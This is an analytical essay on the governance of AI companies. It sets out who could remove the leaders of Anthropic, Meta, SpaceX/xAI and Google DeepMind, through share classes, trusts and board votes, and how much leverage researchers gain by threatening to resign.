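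With Anthropic's stock market listing, such a failsafe would in practice need the founders' agreement, because they now have 50.1 percent of the general vote and the other shareholders could not reach a supermajority without them. The founders would also need support from public shareholders: about 70 percent of their votes if overriding the trust took 85 percent of the general vote, or about half if it took 75 percent. The failsafe is meant to protect investors from the trustees, but it would be most useful to investors when the founders also wanted the trustees gone.

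### The five classes of shares

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each and began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (Negi, 2026). The company has five classes of stock, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors, with some exceptions | No |
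| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote, which includes the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

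The trust's 100 percent of the Class T vote and the founders' 50.1 percent of the general vote apply to different decisions, so they shouldn't be added or compared. Together, the trust and the founders can elect the whole board. Anthropic's prospectus says that the Class T directors will be a majority of the board's "authorized" members. The founders therefore can't outnumber the Class T directors by adding seats, but vacancies could still leave the Class T directors without a majority of the directors in office.

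Class F is a single share held by a company called Founder LLC, whose members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. The members decide by majority how to vote the share, so any four of them can control the general vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Dario Amodei therefore can't use the share to protect himself unless at least three other members agree, whereas Musk needs nobody's help at SpaceX.

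The founders own much less of Anthropic than this vote suggests. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for charitable and other public purposes, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, or about 1.4 percent of the company, and all seven together own about 10 percent. At the listing price, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder can give away up to 98 percent without losing a say over Class F.

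Anthropic justifies the founders' voting power by calling the seven of them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Even if all public investors voted together, they would lose to the founders by 0.2 percentage points. Two charities that own Anthropic shares have also given Amodei irrevocable proxies, which let him vote on their behalf.

### When founders disagree or leave

Founder LLC has seven members, so it will reach a majority on any yes-or-no question unless somebody abstains. If one founder leaves, the remaining six could split three to three. The Class F share's votes would then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and the public shareholders would decide the outcome, even though they can never outvote founders who agree with each other.

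As founders leave, fewer people control the Class F share. If only three founders remained, two of them could cast 50.1 percent of the vote. If fewer than three remain for 90 days, the Class F share disappears, and the Class A shareholders can elect the three directors whom the founders used to choose.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. It would still elect most of the board, and no other group would have a guaranteed majority of the general vote. But KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says the board would also change to staggered three-year terms. Unless Anthropic's charter lets the trustees remove directors mid-term without cause, they might have to wait years to replace all four. Staggered terms would protect Anthropic from a hostile buyer, but they could also make it harder for the trust to remove a chief executive.

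### The employees' vote

The board's nominating committee can have employees vote on choosing or removing a "designated" Class T director. This is probably one reason Anthropic's prospectus says the trust "generally" has authority over the Class T directors. Employees vote through Class E stock, which the founders don't receive.

A single seat could give employees as much power as the trust or the founders. If the committee gave them one of the four Class T seats, the trust would control three seats, the founders three and the employees one. Decisions take four votes, so any two of these groups could outvote the third.

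This fits Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. But the trust and employees could also overrule the founders. Employees who thought Amodei had hidden a dangerous test result might vote for a director who would dismiss him. In an ordinary dispute with trustees they had never met, most employees would probably support him, since he helped found the company they chose to work for.

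The nominating committee also decides whether employees get to vote, so its membership matters. As a controlled company, Anthropic doesn't need to make the committee independent, and it has put Daniela Amodei on it, according to KSL. If she and her allies had a majority, they could call an employee vote only when they expected to win it, and otherwise leave the decision to the trustees. If the trust's directors had the majority, they could block a vote that might weaken the trust. A board usually appoints its own committees, so four Class T directors acting together could probably change the committee's membership before it acted.

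Employees who go to work for a competitor lose their Class E stock, so they can no longer vote on who runs Anthropic. The stock pays nothing, so losing it wouldn't stop anyone from leaving for a better job. OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023 and could influence the board only by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees may sometimes be able to choose a director instead, which is a less destructive way to object. A vote would also show how many employees support the chief executive, because they could support him without promising to quit.

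### Counting the votes to dismiss Amodei

In October 2026 the six directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei; Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected; and the trust's three directors, Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell. Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Liddell worked in the Trump White House. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs the board.

If all seven board seats are full and Anthropic follows Delaware's default voting rules, dismissing Dario Amodei takes four votes. If both Amodeis vote against it, the four votes must come from either all four Class T directors or Razavi and any three of them, which makes five possible groups. If Daniela Amodei might also vote to dismiss her brother, any four of the six directors other than him would be enough, which makes 15 possible groups.

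With one Class T seat vacant, a majority of the six remaining directors is still four. Only four of the six are not Amodeis, so Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan and Razavi would all have to agree to remove Dario Amodei. The vacancy has the same effect as giving him another vote, because any one of the four could block his removal.

The listing also changed Razavi's position. Holders of preferred stock had elected her, but the founders' share now decides the election for her seat. If the trust's three directors needed her vote to dismiss the chief executive, four founders would have enough votes to replace her. She might vote for the dismissal anyway, especially if she cared more about Anthropic's value or safety than about her seat. But if the founders heard about the plan in time, they could remove her first.

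Amodei might also recuse himself because of his conflict of interest, though Delaware's default rules don't prevent a director from voting on his own dismissal as an officer. Recusal would help his opponents only if he left the meeting, because the rules require a majority of the directors present, including any who abstain.

| Seats filled | Who is present | Votes needed | Groups that can dismiss him without Daniela Amodei |
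|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | All seven directors | 4 | Any four of the other five (5 groups) |
| Seven | Everyone except Dario Amodei | 4 | Any four of the other five (5 groups) |
| Seven | Everyone except both Amodeis | 3 | Any three of the other five (10 groups) |
| Six | All six directors | 4 | All four other directors (1 group) |
| Six | Everyone except Dario Amodei | 3 | Any three of the other four (4 groups) |
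| Six | Everyone except both Amodeis | 3 | Any three of the other four (4 groups) |

The chief executive's absence makes no difference on a full board, because four votes are a majority of both seven and six directors. If one seat is vacant, his absence lowers the number of votes needed from four to three, so the trust's three directors could dismiss him without Razavi's vote. They couldn't count on his absence, because a chief executive who expected to lose could stay in the meeting.

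The charter in force in October also let the chief executive break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. This wouldn't protect Amodei from dismissal, because he would have a conflict of interest and a tied vote to dismiss him would fail anyway. The rule mattered more for other decisions, because if Amodei, his sister and Razavi voted against the trust's three directors, Amodei could break the tie. If the charter kept this rule after the listing, he could do the same whenever one of the trust's seats was empty.

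### What the trustees could do first

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trustees can't tell a director how to vote and have no authority to manage the company or set its strategy. Bilanz describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but according to loops, the October charter gave the trustees advance notice of certain actions, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model. To block one of these actions, they would need directors who agreed with them.

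If the trustees wanted to remove Amodei, they could fill the vacant board seat and replace any Class T director who supported him. Four directors who agreed with the trustees could then dismiss him without a vote from Razavi or any founder. If the trustees decide by majority, three of them could start this process, whether the trust had four or five members. Because the trust holds the only Class T share, it would not need a shareholder meeting if the charter let it act by written consent.

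Finding new directors quickly and secretly would be the hard part. The trustees must consult the company on "certain key matters" as well as on their own appointments, and a request for internal documents about Amodei would also attract attention. If they dismissed a Class T director for refusing to act, that director would have good reason to tell the other directors. OpenAI's board kept its plan secret in 2023 partly because nobody outside a small group had to act before the vote. Anthropic's trustees would have to replace Kreps first to have the same advantage.

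The founders couldn't use their 50.1 percent vote to remove the new Class T directors, because it doesn't cover those seats. Their best hope would be the nominating committee, which could try to send the removal of a designated director, or the choice of a replacement, to the employees before the board voted on Amodei. If the employees supported him and chose the fourth director, the trustees would have only three reliable votes and would again need the vote of Razavi or one of the Amodeis.

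Opponents could also go to court. The trust agreement allows Anthropic, and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, to enforce the trust's purpose, which includes both the public interest and shareholders' financial interests. Shareholders could argue that the trustees had ignored the damage a dismissal would do to the company, and the trustees would reply that they had weighed that damage against a serious risk. If the trustees had investigated carefully and had no personal interest in the result, a court would probably be reluctant to decide which side was right. A lawsuit might then be more likely to delay the dismissal than to prevent it.

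After a valid dismissal, Amodei would still be a director, since a board can't remove its own members. He would also keep his vote in Founder LLC unless its rules tied membership to working at Anthropic. If they did, founders who resigned in protest would give up their power over the company, and if fewer than three remained, the Class F share would disappear after 90 days. The founders would then have to choose between threatening to leave and staying to elect three directors who might argue for his return. The trustees would still have to consider whether enough researchers would follow him and whether the suppliers that finance much of Anthropic's computing would keep supporting it.

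Amodei's co-founders could also begin his removal. If four of the other six founders wanted him out, they could use the Class F share to replace all three directors who don't depend on the trust. The new directors would then need only one Class T director to join them for a majority on a board of six or seven, so the trust's directors could protect him only if they all supported him. This seems unlikely while the founders get on, but in selectorate theory's terms, Amodei has to keep the support of both his co-founders and the trustees because neither group can protect him alone.

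### How much of a check the trust provides

Anthropic (2026) presents the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and stresses that trustees hold no equity and are independent of its managers and investors. The legal design supports this view. Anthropic's shareholders, customers and employees can't dismiss a trustee for hurting profits. The trustees also don't sit on the board they appoint, so unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, they don't have to choose between two sets of duties. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Liddell and Narasimhan, both appointed by the trust.

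Mowshowitz thinks the founders are in charge. They run the company day to day, elect three directors and may be able to overrule the trust with the employees' help. The vacancy strengthens his case because it gave the founders' side as many board votes as the trust's directors. But the trustees could have ended that by appointing one more director. If they accept the founders' leadership, it may be because they agree with the founders or defer to them, rather than because they lack legal power. Outsiders can't tell which until there is a serious disagreement.

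Kevin Frazier, the law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen" and a gamble on the trustees' character. He said the founders' involvement in choosing the first trustees could have helped preserve the company's mission, or it could raise doubts about the trustees' independence. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), Frazier and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed the experiment, including what could make safety precautions last when they conflict sharply with profit. Morley and his co-authors, who had helped design the trust, also described it as a "modest experiment".

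Some critics worry instead that independent overseers are too hard to remove. Jesse Fried, another Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the independent board of Ben & Jerry's could do whatever it wanted to the ice-cream maker's owner, Unilever, and that its members "couldn't easily be removed". Several US states sold Unilever investments worth almost $1 billion in total. Anthropic's trustees are similarly hard for investors to remove, and a mistaken dismissal by them could cost shareholders far more. But trustees could do little to resist investors who could easily replace them. Short terms and a shareholder failsafe are reasonable ways to limit the danger, provided that the founders can't use them to remove trustees who have done their job.

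Frazier's description fits the evidence best. On paper, the trustees have a more direct way to dismiss a chief executive than any other group without a financial stake in a leading AI company, but they have never tried to use it. They also left one of their four seats empty for more than four months in 2026, although filling it would have restored their majority without a confrontation with Amodei.

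## Leaders whom no outside coalition can remove

Dario Amodei needs the support of both his co-founders and Anthropic's trustees to keep his job. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX don't need anyone else's support, because each controls enough votes to block or reverse his own dismissal. A leader is irremovable if their dismissal can't last without their consent, which makes them what Tsebelis calls a veto player, in this case over their own job.

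Being impossible to remove is different from being popular. Popular leaders can be very secure, but only until their supporters change their minds. OpenAI's staff brought Altman back in 2023, but they could have chosen not to. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent, Alphabet, won 98.8 percent of the vote when shareholders re-elected him as a director in June 2026, but Alphabet's board could still dismiss him. Zuckerberg won 93.6 percent at Meta's meeting nine days earlier, and would have won about 79 percent without his own votes, according to *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter's analysis. Pichai seems to be more popular with outside shareholders than Zuckerberg, but he is much easier to remove.

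### Zuckerberg at Meta

Zuckerberg owns nearly all of Meta's ten-vote shares. They give him about 61 percent of the votes, though he owns about 13 percent of the company, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta*, a shareholder proposal.

His share of the votes at an actual meeting is even larger, because some other shareholders don't vote. Meta reported that shareholders with about 5.18 billion votes, 92 percent of the total, took part in its annual meeting on May 27, 2026. Zuckerberg had about 3.42 billion of those votes, or about 66 percent, by the newsletter's count from Meta's proxy statement, the document that a company sends to shareholders before a meeting.

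One motion asked Meta's board to give every share one vote. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta* suggested phasing out the founder's extra votes within seven years. The motion received 26.5 percent of the vote, though the newsletter estimates that 85.2 percent of the votes not held by Zuckerberg were in favour. If every other shareholder at the meeting had supported it, it would have received only about 34 percent. The request was not binding, so the board could have refused even if the motion had passed.

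Meta's directors can legally dismiss Zuckerberg. Doing so would take seven votes if all twelve attended and Meta followed Delaware's default rules. But this power isn't effective, because by the next annual meeting he could replace them with people who would reappoint him.

The directors could do something useful while an interim chief executive was in charge, such as delaying the release of a dangerous model. But they would have to be willing to lose their seats for a delay that Zuckerberg could later end. They might do this if they thought a catastrophe was close, but they are unlikely to do it over an ordinary disagreement about testing.

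### Musk at SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk, who had been xAI's chief executive, is chief executive, chairman and chief technical officer of SpaceX, and nobody there ranks above him.

In a later version of the same filing, SpaceX estimated that Musk would have 84.4 percent of the votes after the company went public, counting 350 million shares he had options to buy. Fortune (2026) gives 82.4 percent, apparently without those shares. Musk can vote 1.3 billion restricted shares, which carry about a fifth of all votes, even though he won't fully own them until he meets performance targets and other conditions.

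Musk would control SpaceX even without most of these votes, because he owns more than 90 percent of the Class B shares. Only Class B shareholders can vote on removing him as chief executive, chairman or director. They also elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of eight, and can replace those five at any time without giving a reason or holding a meeting.

Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Reuters that the rule on removing Musk is "not common", because controlling shareholders usually rely on their power to replace the board (Wang and Binnie). Under Musk's arrangement, directors lack even the short period that Meta's directors would have to act against Zuckerberg before he could replace them.

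Musk could also keep his job after selling most of his stock. Class B shares generally turn into ordinary Class A shares when sold, so the class shrinks as Musk sells his. Other people held about 384 million Class B shares when SpaceX made its filing. If they kept theirs, Musk would need only slightly more than that number, about 3 percent of the whole company, to hold a majority of the class. He would still elect five directors and decide whether to remove himself, but he would lose his guaranteed control over the other three board seats. An agreement with the banks that managed the listing generally prevents him from selling until June 2027.

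In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) argue that these rules should worry even investors who consider Musk the best leader for the company. He is 54, and he may no longer be the best choice at 74 or 84. If he dies or becomes incapacitated, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to the managers of his trusts, whom SpaceX's prospectus doesn't name. The company has also promised not to remove him, but it doesn't require him to spend any particular amount of time on it. Bebchuk and Kastiel point out that he spent long periods away from Tesla while he was buying Twitter and later working for the US government.

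In early 2024, Musk said he wanted about 25 percent of the votes at Tesla before making it a leader in AI and robotics. *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026) quotes his reason: "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can’t be overturned." He now has more than three times that share of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI.

### Suing SpaceX's leaders

Shareholders who can't remove a leader may still be able to sue. Texas law and SpaceX's bylaws make this difficult at SpaceX. Shareholders must hold 3 percent of the shares, alone or together, to sue on the company's behalf. That is about 393 million shares, or more than two-thirds of the 556 million that SpaceX planned to sell in its listing. At Anthropic, shareholders with $2 million of stock can sue over the company's public benefit.

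SpaceX's shareholders must bring most disputes to the Texas Business Court. Cases that court can't hear go to private arbitration in Houston. Shareholders give up their right to a jury and can't bring a class action unless the company agrees.

A shareholder who sued would also have to rebut Texas law's presumption that directors and officers acted in good faith and on an informed basis. The shareholder would then have to show a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. If SpaceX's directors approved a dangerous Grok model without reading the test results, their carelessness would probably not be enough for a shareholder to win.

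In TechCrunch's *Forget ‘TechnoKing’* (2026), the law professor Ann Lipton predicts that in most cases "there isn't going to be a lawsuit". She says that until a few years ago, founders of Delaware companies could have extra votes, but in return the courts supervised them more closely. SpaceX warns that a judge might refuse to enforce some of its restrictions.

Even a symbolic protest like the one at Meta would be harder to organise. To propose a motion on most subjects, a shareholder must have held $1 million of stock or 3 percent of the voting shares for six months, and must ask holders of at least 67 percent of the votes for their support. Shareholders other than Musk together have less than 20 percent of the votes, so nobody can meet this last condition without asking him.

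### xAI's abandoned public benefit status

xAI once had a legal commitment to the public. Musk founded it in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, with the purpose of having a positive effect on society and the environment. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report.

xAI gave up this status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites a CNBC report based on state records. The public learned of the change only the following year. Musk was then in a legal dispute with OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its own public mission.

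Benefit corporation status may not have restrained xAI much while it lasted, since it generally leaves directors a lot of discretion. But the annual report would have given outsiders some information about the company. OpenAI had to negotiate with two attorneys general before it could restructure, because it had begun as a charity. xAI had always been a for-profit business, so no official had a similar charitable interest to protect.

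### Google DeepMind and its superiors

Google DeepMind develops models as capable as those of the other companies here, but its leader has a superior who can replace him. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, was its chief executive until August 2026, when a reorganisation made him chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory as a senior vice president (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*).

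The change doesn't appear to have been a dismissal. Hassabis said that leaving daily operations would let him concentrate on the broader development of artificial general intelligence, which he thought was "close at hand", according to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI. However, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the restructuring followed model delays and several prominent departures. Pichai could have forced Hassabis out without a shareholder vote, and he can replace Kavukcuoglu in the same way.

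Pichai answers to Alphabet's board. Seven of its ten directors are independent, including the chair, John Hennessy, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). The other three are Pichai and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Under Delaware's default rules, any six of the independent directors could dismiss Pichai, even if both founders objected.

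The founders could then reverse the decision by electing a new board. Page has 27.4 percent of the votes and Brin has 25.3 percent, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. Together they have a majority of 52.7 percent, so they can keep or remove Pichai if they agree.

If the founders disagreed, the other shareholders would decide. Page would need about 48 percent of the remaining votes to win, and Brin about 52 percent. An outside investor with a few percent of the votes could then have a lot of influence, though it has almost none while the founders agree.

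Alphabet's two founders can therefore outvote all other shareholders when they act together, and they can replace the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. This gives Pichai less freedom than Zuckerberg or Musk. He would have to persuade the board, and probably both founders, that delaying an important model for safety reasons was justified, and he could lawfully be dismissed for releasing a dangerous one.

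### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's leaders sought more independence from Google, which had bought the laboratory in 2014 and was paying for its large losses. In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two sides had negotiated for years and that Google had ended the talks in late April.

*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises one proposal to make DeepMind partly separate from Google and another to give it a legal structure of the kind that nonprofits use. The founders reportedly believed that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Google rejected these proposals, and an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead.

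DeepMind was in a weak position to negotiate. Its founders had already sold the company, so they had no votes to force a change, and they needed Google's money to continue their research. The change would have left Google paying for the laboratory with less control over the results. It is much easier to give an independent body power over a company before selling it. Anthropic set up its trust while its founders still controlled the company, and OpenAI began as a charity before it took large investments.

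The ethics board was a poor substitute for what DeepMind had requested. Executives who owed their jobs to Google's leaders could advise against a project, but they had little protection if those leaders disagreed. An independent board might have been able to refuse permission without its members being removed.

### Whether an irremovable leader is good for safety

Entrenchment is any arrangement that makes a leader hard to replace. The best argument for it is that safety can be expensive. Suppose that delaying a model for six months would cost Meta's shareholders $10 billion. Zuckerberg would lose about $1.3 billion and the other shareholders would lose the rest, but they couldn't remove him for it. A chief executive without this protection might release the model to keep the job.

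Secure leaders may also have less reason to hide bad news, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suggested in their study of corporate fraud. A founder who can't lose his job could admit that a model had failed its safety tests without worrying that the directors would use the admission against him.

But the same votes would protect Zuckerberg if he ignored the test results and released the model. Because he owns only about 13 percent of the company, he would receive about that share of the profits from rushing a model out and bear about that share of the company's losses if it caused a disaster. Money therefore affects his decision less than it would if he owned the whole company, and his own opinions matter more. That is helpful if he is worried about dangerous AI, and harmful if he mostly wants to beat his competitors. His opinions could also change, and the other shareholders could not vote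 him out.

Outside shareholders might not do better if they had control. The 2026 votes at Meta and Alphabet give some idea of what these shareholders want. The estimates in the last column leave out Zuckerberg's votes at Meta and all the ten-vote shares at Alphabet, on the assumption that the owners of those shares followed the board's advice.

| Motion | Company | Support | Estimated support without insiders |
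|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | Meta | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| One vote for every share | Alphabet | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Oversight of data used for AI | Meta | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Oversight of data used for AI | Alphabet | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Data protection and AI chatbots | Meta | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Risks of AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| AI oversight by the board's audit committee | Alphabet | 3.7% | 11.5% |

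Outside shareholders overwhelmingly wanted more power, but most of them voted against every motion on AI. The founders' votes widened these defeats but didn't change the results. None of the motions proposed delaying or stopping a dangerous model, and some investors may have thought the proposed reports would be useless. Still, the votes give little reason to expect that equal voting rights would make either company more cautious.

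Outside control might help more after an accident. Shareholders who oppose extra reports might still want a new chief executive if a model caused enormous damage and the share price collapsed. At Alphabet they could press the board and the founders to replace Pichai, but at Meta and SpaceX they could only sell their shares or try to persuade Zuckerberg or Musk to leave.

Entrenchment makes a company's safety depend more on one person, who could make the company more cautious than investors would tolerate, or more reckless. A founder's record and stated beliefs therefore deserve more attention at Meta or SpaceX than at a company whose board can correct a bad choice.

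### How dual-class companies perform

Research on dual-class companies mostly measures shareholder returns rather than safety, but it can help test the claim that founders with secure control make better long-term decisions.

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, compared dual-class and single-class technology companies that had gone public in the United States since 1980. Lichtenberg reports that, over their first three years, shares in the dual-class companies did about 19 percentage points better than comparable stocks on average, while shares in the single-class companies did 2.4 points worse.

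The founders' extra votes may not have caused this difference. Investors are more likely to accept unequal votes from a company they badly want to own, so the most promising companies may find it easiest to adopt them. Those companies might have done just as well with equal votes. The older results also may not apply to the newest companies, because dual-class shares have become much more common. In 2025, 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States had them, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades.

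Three years is also a short time for a founder who can stay for decades. CII (2026), a council of large investors such as pension funds, argues that unequal votes tend to entrench managers and reduce a company's value over the longer term. Both claims could be true if founders are especially valuable when a company is young and become less suitable as it grows. Ritter's figures can't show whether this happens, and they provide little evidence about Google and Meta today, since Google went public in 2004 and Meta in 2012.

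CII would let founders have extra votes, but wants those votes to expire within seven years of a listing unless the holders of each class of shares vote to extend them. A founder could then spend money on safety for several years without fear of dismissal, but would eventually have to persuade other shareholders to renew the arrangement. They might refuse because the founder had been reckless or had spent too much on safety. SpaceX's charter has no such time limit.

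## What key staff can force by threatening to leave

Nobody can vote Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk out, but their researchers can resign, and neither man could build an advanced AI model without them. OpenAI's employees had no votes in November 2023, but Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain ended the crisis. That case was unusual because nearly all the staff wanted the same thing. More often, a few employees object to something their leaders are doing, and the leaders have to decide whether keeping them is worth a concession.

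### Exit and voice

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes exit from voice in companies, political parties and states. People who exit don't have to argue their case, because managers notice when customers or employees leave. Managers learn more about what is wrong from voice, but they can ignore it.

Managers listen more carefully to people who could leave. But if leaving is easy, people may not bother to complain, and those who care most about quality often go first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though trucks competed with it. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to trucks, and the railway could manage without their fares because the government covered its losses. Loyalty can help, because people who feel attached to an organisation put off leaving and spend longer trying to improve it.

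Hirschman also considered organisations that harm the public. Someone who stops buying a bad car is rid of it, but a researcher who leaves an AI company is still affected by whatever the company builds. He thought people in this position could talk themselves into staying indefinitely, because having somebody sensible inside seems more important as the organisation becomes more dangerous.

### What makes the threat believable

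Suppose a researcher earns $2 million a year, a competitor would pay her $1.8 million, and she would forfeit $3 million in shares by leaving. Resigning would cost her $3.2 million in the first year, so her employer may doubt that she would leave over a disagreement about safety. If she could keep the shares, resigning would cost her only $200,000.

When a researcher threatens to leave, the chief executive has to compare the cost of meeting her demand with the expected cost of losing her. If there is a 20 percent chance that she will leave, and replacing her would cost $50 million, the expected loss is $10 million. It would make sense to drop a $5 million project to keep her, but not to delay a model at a cost of $500 million. If 100 researchers threatened to leave together, and losing them all would cost $5 billion, the same 20 percent chance would mean an expected loss of $1 billion, so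 the delay would be cheaper.

Employees therefore have the most leverage when they are hard to replace, a competitor would hire them, they can act together, and they can leave without losing their shares. The best AI researchers clearly meet the first two conditions. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist, quotes an AI specialist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown. Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) reports that competition for such people pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

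An employee's leverage depends more on how hard they are to replace than on how senior they are. OpenAI lost its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, in August 2026, two days after Brad Lightcap resigned. Capital's *Plecări în lanț de la Open AI înainte de listarea la bursă* (2026) reported that investors were watching because the company was preparing to go public, but that it already had a new head of revenue.

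Acting together is harder, because somebody has to find out who else is willing. Petitions help with this. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed one called Pacing the Frontier. It showed each signatory how many colleagues shared their concerns, though signing it was not a threat to resign.

### The departures that created Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, resigned in late 2020. Several colleagues left at about the same time, and together they founded Anthropic in 2021. Some of them had helped create GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model, so they were very hard to replace. They also had an alternative to staying, because investors were willing to fund a new company and put $124 million into its first round.

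Amodei and the others who left OpenAI made little attempt to bargain. Amodei has since said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and that people with their own should go and pursue it. OpenAI lost much of its research leadership, but Altman stayed in charge and the company released ChatGPT less than two years later.

The departures gave OpenAI's remaining staff more leverage, because a competitor that stressed safety could now hire them. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, moved to Anthropic in 2024. But the departures also removed a group of senior researchers who might have supported OpenAI's board in November 2023, when it had almost no allies among the staff. They also added another company to the AI race, and many safety researchers now blame that race for the danger.

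### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI could make it very expensive for employees to leave and then criticise the company. In May of that year, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to disparage OpenAI or reveal that the agreement existed, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused to sign, although his shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

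Someone who left quietly for a better job could sign the agreement and keep all their shares. The agreements mainly discouraged the departures most likely to make a safety problem public. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the sales in which staff exchanged shares for cash, so even people who kept their shares had a reason not to annoy the company.

Piper's report came out just after Ilya Sutskever and Leike had resigned from OpenAI and Leike had complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Altman said that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to vested shares, but *Vox* then published company documents with his signature that contained such terms. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI had promised not to take back anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it.

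Publicity probably did more to force this change than the threat of further resignations, though the two are hard to separate. A company that pays its researchers largely in shares can't easily recruit if candidates think it might take the shares back. OpenAI also gave up little by making the change, since it said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

### The campaign against Brockman's donations

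In 2026, OpenAI employees objected to a political donation by the company's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that backs pro-AI candidates for the US Congress, and the fund expected another $25 million early in 2026. Brockman said he had donated in a personal capacity, but some employees saw the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation.

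On June 1, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post about the company's political views for employees, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages. The published post said that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. Ten days after it appeared, Brockman told staff that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The public didn't learn of this until the end of September.

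Lovely credits the employees with the reversal. So does the Guardrails Alliance, a rival fund to which OpenAI employees planned to give more than $200,000, although it also mentions outside pressure. The staff may not have caused the reversal alone. The second payment, due by the end of March, was already late when Brockman wrote to them, and he had said in May that he disagreed with some of the fund's spending. But the reason he gave was the effect on people at OpenAI, which supports Lovely's account.

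It was also an easy concession. Brockman kept $25 million and his job, and the fund still had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI didn't have to delay a model or give up any revenue.

Employees may have won a more valuable change in OpenAI's own policy. According to Curi, they say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers, and OpenAI later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. OpenAI's spokesperson attributed its positions to how quickly its technology was advancing, and other sources told Curi that executives were responding to public hostility and safety incidents. The staff probably had more influence because outside pressure was already making what they wanted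 attractive to the company.

OpenAI employees also showed their preferences through political donations. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that these donations were closer to Anthropic's side than to that of OpenAI's leaders. A chief executive who reads the donation records can see that the disagreement goes beyond a few outspoken researchers.

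### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his posts had 169 million views five days later.

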